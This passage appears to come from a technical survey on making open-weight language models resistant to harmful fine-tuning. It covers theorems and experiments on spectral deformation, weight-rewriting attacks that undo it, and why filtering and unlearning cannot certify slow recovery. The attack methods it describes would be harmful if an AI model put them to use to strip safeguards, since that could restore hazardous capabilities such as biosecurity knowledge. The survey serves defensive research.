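The limit on an image perturbation approximates visual similarity. It keeps the correct label fixed, so researchers can agree on what counts as an error, and it lets them compare defences against the same set of attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find no such limit for fine-tuning attacks and describe the attacker as strictly more powerful because it can change both the input and the model.

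The two attackers also have different goals. An image attacker sends inputs to someone else's classifier to make it err. Rando and colleagues point out that letting this attacker fine-tune the classifier would make the problem trivial, because a few steps of training could ruin its accuracy. A tamperer modifies a private copy of a language model to give it an ability, and damage to its other abilities may not matter.

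A limit on how far the weights may move would be a poor substitute for the limit on pixels, because the distance between weights is little guide to how much the model has changed or how much work the change took. In the network from the previous section, which multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) are about 99 units apart but give identical outputs. If the weights start at the second pair, raising b by only 0.01 doubles every output.

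The natural budget for a tamperer is cost. Let C(θ) be the lowest cost at which an attacker can give the released weights θ a harmful capability, and let C₀ be the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. The attacker can always ignore the released weights, so

$$C(\theta)\le C_0\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

No model can resist every attacker, but this limit is not a trade-off because it applies equally to capable and useless models. A trade-off could exist only for budgets below C₀, and it would mean that every model able to withstand such a budget is less capable than the best model that cannot. Showing that a model withstands a budget requires a lower bound on C(θ) that covers every method the attacker might use, which is much harder to prove than the success of one attack.

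The theorems about images also concern functions, whereas tamper resistance depends on the weights. A classifier's outputs determine both its standard and its robust accuracy, but language models with identical outputs can take very different amounts of fine-tuning to change, as spectral deformation demonstrates. A proof that covers every possible function from inputs to outputs can therefore leave open whether tamper resistance requires a loss of capability.

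### Four arguments and their counterparts

| Argument about images | Counterpart for weights | Support for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The most accurate classifier uses features that are easy to attack | Harmful and harmless tasks share structure | A theorem for linear models, about learning speed only |
| There are too few training images | There are too few simulated attacks, or too little retain data | Experiments, for simulated attacks |
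| Networks are too small | Resistance uses up parameters | None |
| Classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist | Hazardous knowledge is separable from useful knowledge | Experiments, for some subjects |

The argument about conflict over features carries over to weights most closely. A model that understands ordinary virology already has much of what it needs to learn hazardous virology, so a safeguard that obstructs one may obstruct the other. Zheng and colleagues make this exact in a linear model, where the selectivity bound limits how much a developer can slow a harmful task without slowing a similar harmless one.

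But the released model loses no accuracy in that setting, so the conflict is between resistance and how easily the model can be fine-tuned for benign uses. The bound also applies only to attackers who train by gradient descent. The attacker's problem here is ordinary linear regression, which can be solved directly instead of in many small steps.

For deep networks there are only measurements of particular methods, such as TAR's capability loss, and these are weak evidence that the tasks themselves conflict.

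Schmidt and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can need many more training images than an ordinary one, and this argument from limited data has experimental support. Developers who train a safeguard against simulated attacks on weights face a similar problem, because the safeguard may fail against attacks outside the sample. But the theorem assumes that samples come from a fixed distribution, and a real attacker chooses a method after the model is released.

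In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li and colleagues tested four defences for image generators and classifiers by changing one part of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the training configuration or the form of the starting weights. The defences were meant to block capabilities such as imitating five artists' styles and recognising models of car. The changes substantially weakened the protection. In many cases the defended model relearned the capability nearly as well as an undefended one, and in some it learned at least as fast.

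One of the four defences, Zheng and colleagues' method, calculates curvature from a single harmful dataset. Another, CLAMP, was designed to last for thousands of training steps. Both had looked effective in their developers' tests, which used attacks similar to the ones the defences were built against.

These experiments show that the safeguards overfit, but not whether simulating more attacks would fix the problem or how it would affect the released model's ability. On CIFAR-10, training on more images raised both standard and robust accuracy. Adding one missing kind of attack to TAR's training greatly improved its protection against that kind, but there is no similar evidence that more retain data would reduce its capability loss.

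Bubeck and Sellke's law sets a minimum number of parameters for a model that fits noisy data smoothly. No theorem so far sets a comparable minimum for a tamper-resistant model, although in one of the 2026 theorems the attacker's copy of the model has to grow.

Yang and colleagues proved that if image classes are far enough apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust. This argument does not carry over to weights, because separating hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge does not guarantee that a model can be both capable and tamper-resistant. Suppose the harmful task and the useful ones depend on entirely different weights. The developer can then erase the harmful weights without affecting anything else, but an attacker can retrain them just as freely and restore the harmful capability.

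It is also unclear how separable real knowledge is, because subjects have no measure of distance like the one for images. Casper and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that filtering training data gives more durable protection for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a filter that did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the details of the filter may matter. Harmful capabilities closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them, remain an open problem.

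### What it costs to undo slow training

The first theorems about weights came with spectral deformation, a method that slows training by inflating the singular values of a model's weight matrices. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker can reverse this kind of slowdown using resources proportional to the model's size.

Their argument has two parts. The first identifies which changes can make the largest curvature of the loss arbitrarily high while leaving the model's outputs the same. It assumes that:

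- the network alternates linear layers with simple nonlinear functions;
- those functions never greatly magnify a difference between two inputs, and their first two derivatives are similarly limited;
- the inputs have a maximum size.

Under these assumptions, only changes to the weight matrices can make the curvature grow without limit. The curvature is built from products of the inputs, the derivatives of the nonlinear functions and the weights, and the inputs and derivatives are bounded. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to common architectures, including transformers, under further technical conditions.

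The second part gives the price of reversing such a change. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with n layers. For any whole number k, an attacker can achieve

$$M\;\longrightarrow\;M^{1/k}\qquad\text{with at most }(k-1)\,n\text{ additional layers}.$$

The attacker's copy then has about k times as many layers and gives the same outputs. For a network with 32 layers and an M of one million, the formula gives:

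| k | Largest singular value | Additional layers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 3 | 100 | 64 |
| 6 | 10 | 160 |

If training works normally once the largest singular value falls to some level m, the attacker needs k to be about ln M / ln m. The defender can choose a much larger multiplier M, but k grows only with its logarithm, so squaring M doubles k.

In practice the overhead rose somewhat faster. Rosati and colleagues applied the defence to every layer of a small language model. Restoring normal training then took about 4 times as many parameters as the defended model had at a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times as many at one million and 10 times as many at ten million. They suggest that even moderate singular values compound when they occur in many layers. At the highest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training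 step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases might deter a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the resources an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues think general attacks that need fewer resources are unlikely, but acknowledge that an attacker who recognised spectral deformation could exploit its construction. They also exclude attackers with the resources to train a new model or to distil the released one by training another model on its outputs.

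### Whether the limit covers every defence that slows training

In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues state that the limit applies to any method that works by making harmful training slow. Their theorems do not support a claim that broad, because they cover only changes that preserve the model's outputs and slow training by raising its largest curvature, and a model can be slow to train for other reasons.

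The plateaus studied by Nguyen and colleagues are one. For a loss L whose curvature is positive in every direction, with a smallest curvature of σ_min and a minimum value of L*, they prove that

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}\big(L(\theta)-L^{*}\big).$$

Suppose the harmful loss is 2 above its minimum and its gradient has length 0.01. By the inequality, the smallest curvature is then at most 0.000025. If the largest curvature is 1, an ordinary value, the condition number is at least 40,000. The model is hard to train because some directions are very flat, although none is unusually steep.

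For a loss of this shape, each step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 lowers the loss by at most the squared length of the gradient. That squared length is 0.0001 at the start and never increases during training. Halving the excess loss therefore takes at least 10,000 steps, and the attacker has no inflated singular values to reduce. A real language model's loss is not this simple, but the example shows that the February theorems do not cover every way of slowing gradient descent.

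An appendix to the February paper supports the narrower reading. Rosati and colleagues measured the singular values of models protected by earlier defences and found them close to those of the ordinary model, with none above about 15. During failed attacks, several of these models entered a phase in which the gradients were small and the loss hardly changed. They conclude that the framework does not rule out these defences as a class.

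The paper does report an experiment in which the defences failed. At one training setting, seven defended models had stayed below 60% on the biosecurity test for 510 steps. After a change to their weights that took little compute and left their outputs the same, six of them passed 60%, with each model's average between 23 and 196 steps. The seventh, TAR, reached an average of only 51%, and at least one of its runs broke down. The same change sped up the undefended model from 100 steps to 20, so part of the speedup was unrelated to the defences. The model defended with the unlearning method GradDiff still took 196 steps, about ten times as many as the undefended one.

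The evidence for a general limit therefore consists of a proof for defences that inflate singular values and experiments on defences that flatten the loss. In those experiments most of the protection disappeared, but no theorem guarantees that an attacker can always achieve this with little compute.

### Why removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

Data filtering and unlearning do not depend on curvature. They aim to leave the model with nothing to recover. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery, even though it seems reasonable to expect that an attacker would have to teach the model from the beginning.

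They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict another. For filtering, the two quantities are the excluded documents and the finished weights. For unlearning, they are the correct answers to the harmful task and the internal activations the model would have to use to produce them. A *certificate* is a rule B that turns the information γ(θ) in a released model into a minimum recovery time.

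The main argument concerns function-preserving reparameterizations. Such a change leaves the information as it was, so a certificate must give every version of the model the same minimum. But the versions can recover at different speeds. If τ(θ) is the recovery time under a given attack, and T_g(θ) runs over the versions, then

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\;\le\;\inf_g\,\tau\big(T_g(\theta)\big).$$

The certificate can promise no more than the recovery time of the fastest version.

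To see how the speeds come to differ, suppose a matrix A rewrites the weights without changing the loss. Gradient descent on the rewritten weights then has the same effect as the following update on the original ones:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,P\,\nabla L(\theta_t),\qquad P=A^{-1}A^{-\top}.$$

In the two-weight network, multiplying a by 100 and dividing b by 100 gives P the diagonal entries 1/10,000 and 10,000. This makes a learn 10,000 times more slowly and b 10,000 times faster, although both versions of the network contain the same information.

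Under this argument alone, a certificate could still be useful if every version of a model without the information were slow to train. Rosati and colleagues give a counterexample. The input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer is x itself, and the model outputs ax. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, and the model then answers every input correctly.

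The example also applies to filtering. If the model has a second, separate set of weights for a useful task, and only those are trained, on harmless data, then the excluded data influence none of the weights. Recovery still takes one step and leaves the useful ability unchanged. A certificate that covers all models and depends only on information therefore cannot guarantee that recovery takes more than one step.

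A small variation shows how much recovery depends on the choice of weights. Suppose the output is abx. The weights (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both give zero for every input, and neither pair contains information about the answer. One step from (0, 1) again produces a perfect model, but at (0, 0) both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

Conversely, recovery times can differ even when the weights keep all the information. Rosati and colleagues consider a model with a single weight that trains on one harmful example, labelled +1 or −1, and many harmless ones labelled 0. Later harmless examples shrink the weight towards zero, but its sign always reveals the harmful label. With a learning rate of 0.9 in the original training and 0.1 in the attack, the attack takes 8 steps to reduce the loss to 0.001 if the harmful example came last, and 30 if ten harmless ones followed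 it. In tests on a 160-million-parameter language model, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data had appeared later in training.

An experiment with BERT-Tiny compares removed knowledge with knowledge that the model never had. The team trained the model on a task where guessing gives about 50%, removed the ability, and then counted the steps needed to restore it:

| Starting model | Recovery time |
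|---|---|
| Pretrained, never trained on the task | 75 steps |
| Trained on the task, ability then removed | 252 steps |
| Random weights | More than 1,000 steps |

The pretrained model that had never learned the task recovered faster than the one whose ability had been removed, contrary to what O'Brien and colleagues had expected. The model that had never learned the task also did worse on the abilities the developer wanted to keep, so the two models were not perfectly matched. In a separate run with a single random seed, rewriting the weights of the model whose ability had been removed shortened its recovery from 280 steps to 25 without changing its outputs.

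The theorem is a worst-case result, and its main example has one weight and a task that the input already solves. Real hazardous knowledge consists of many facts that an attacker must supply, so filtering may still slow recovery greatly. Rosati and colleagues agree that filtering can be useful, and limit their conclusion to certificates based on information alone. A valid guarantee would also have to bound the progress any permitted attack could make at every point in its training. They cite a companion paper from July 2026, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, as work on such guarantees, which hold only under stated assumptions about the attack.

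### Limits on security and losses of ability

None of these theorems proves that tamper resistance reduces a model's general ability. They limit how resistant a model can be, but proving a capability loss would require a limit on how capable a sufficiently resistant model can be. Spectral deformation and the one-step example both show that a defence could have no effect on ability and still fail.

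A developer can use spectral deformation to make a model very hard to train without changing its outputs, as long as the attacker uses a fixed training method and never rewrites the weights. Against such a naive attacker, tamper resistance requires no loss of the released model's abilities, although the model also becomes useless for harmless fine-tuning.

Against an attacker who can rewrite the weights, however, resistance depends on the shortest recovery time among the versions the attacker can reach. If the attacker could, with little compute, reach every set of weights that computes the same function, resistance would depend only on the function, as robust accuracy does for images. An argument like that of Tsipras and colleagues might then apply, but it would have to show that every function above a certain level of general ability can be turned into a harmful one with little training.

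The existing evidence for such a conflict is at most suggestive. Casper and colleagues observe that methods which withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to cause major losses of general knowledge and fluency, but this covers only the methods people have tried. The BERT-Tiny experiment suggests a possible cause. The pretrained model learned the new task in 75 steps, while a randomly initialized one needed more than 1,000, presumably because pretraining had given the first model features that help with many tasks. A useful model needs such features, and they may also make harmful tasks quicker to learn. But the randomly initialized model had no useful abilities to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show how much resistance a developer could gain by giving up a little ability.
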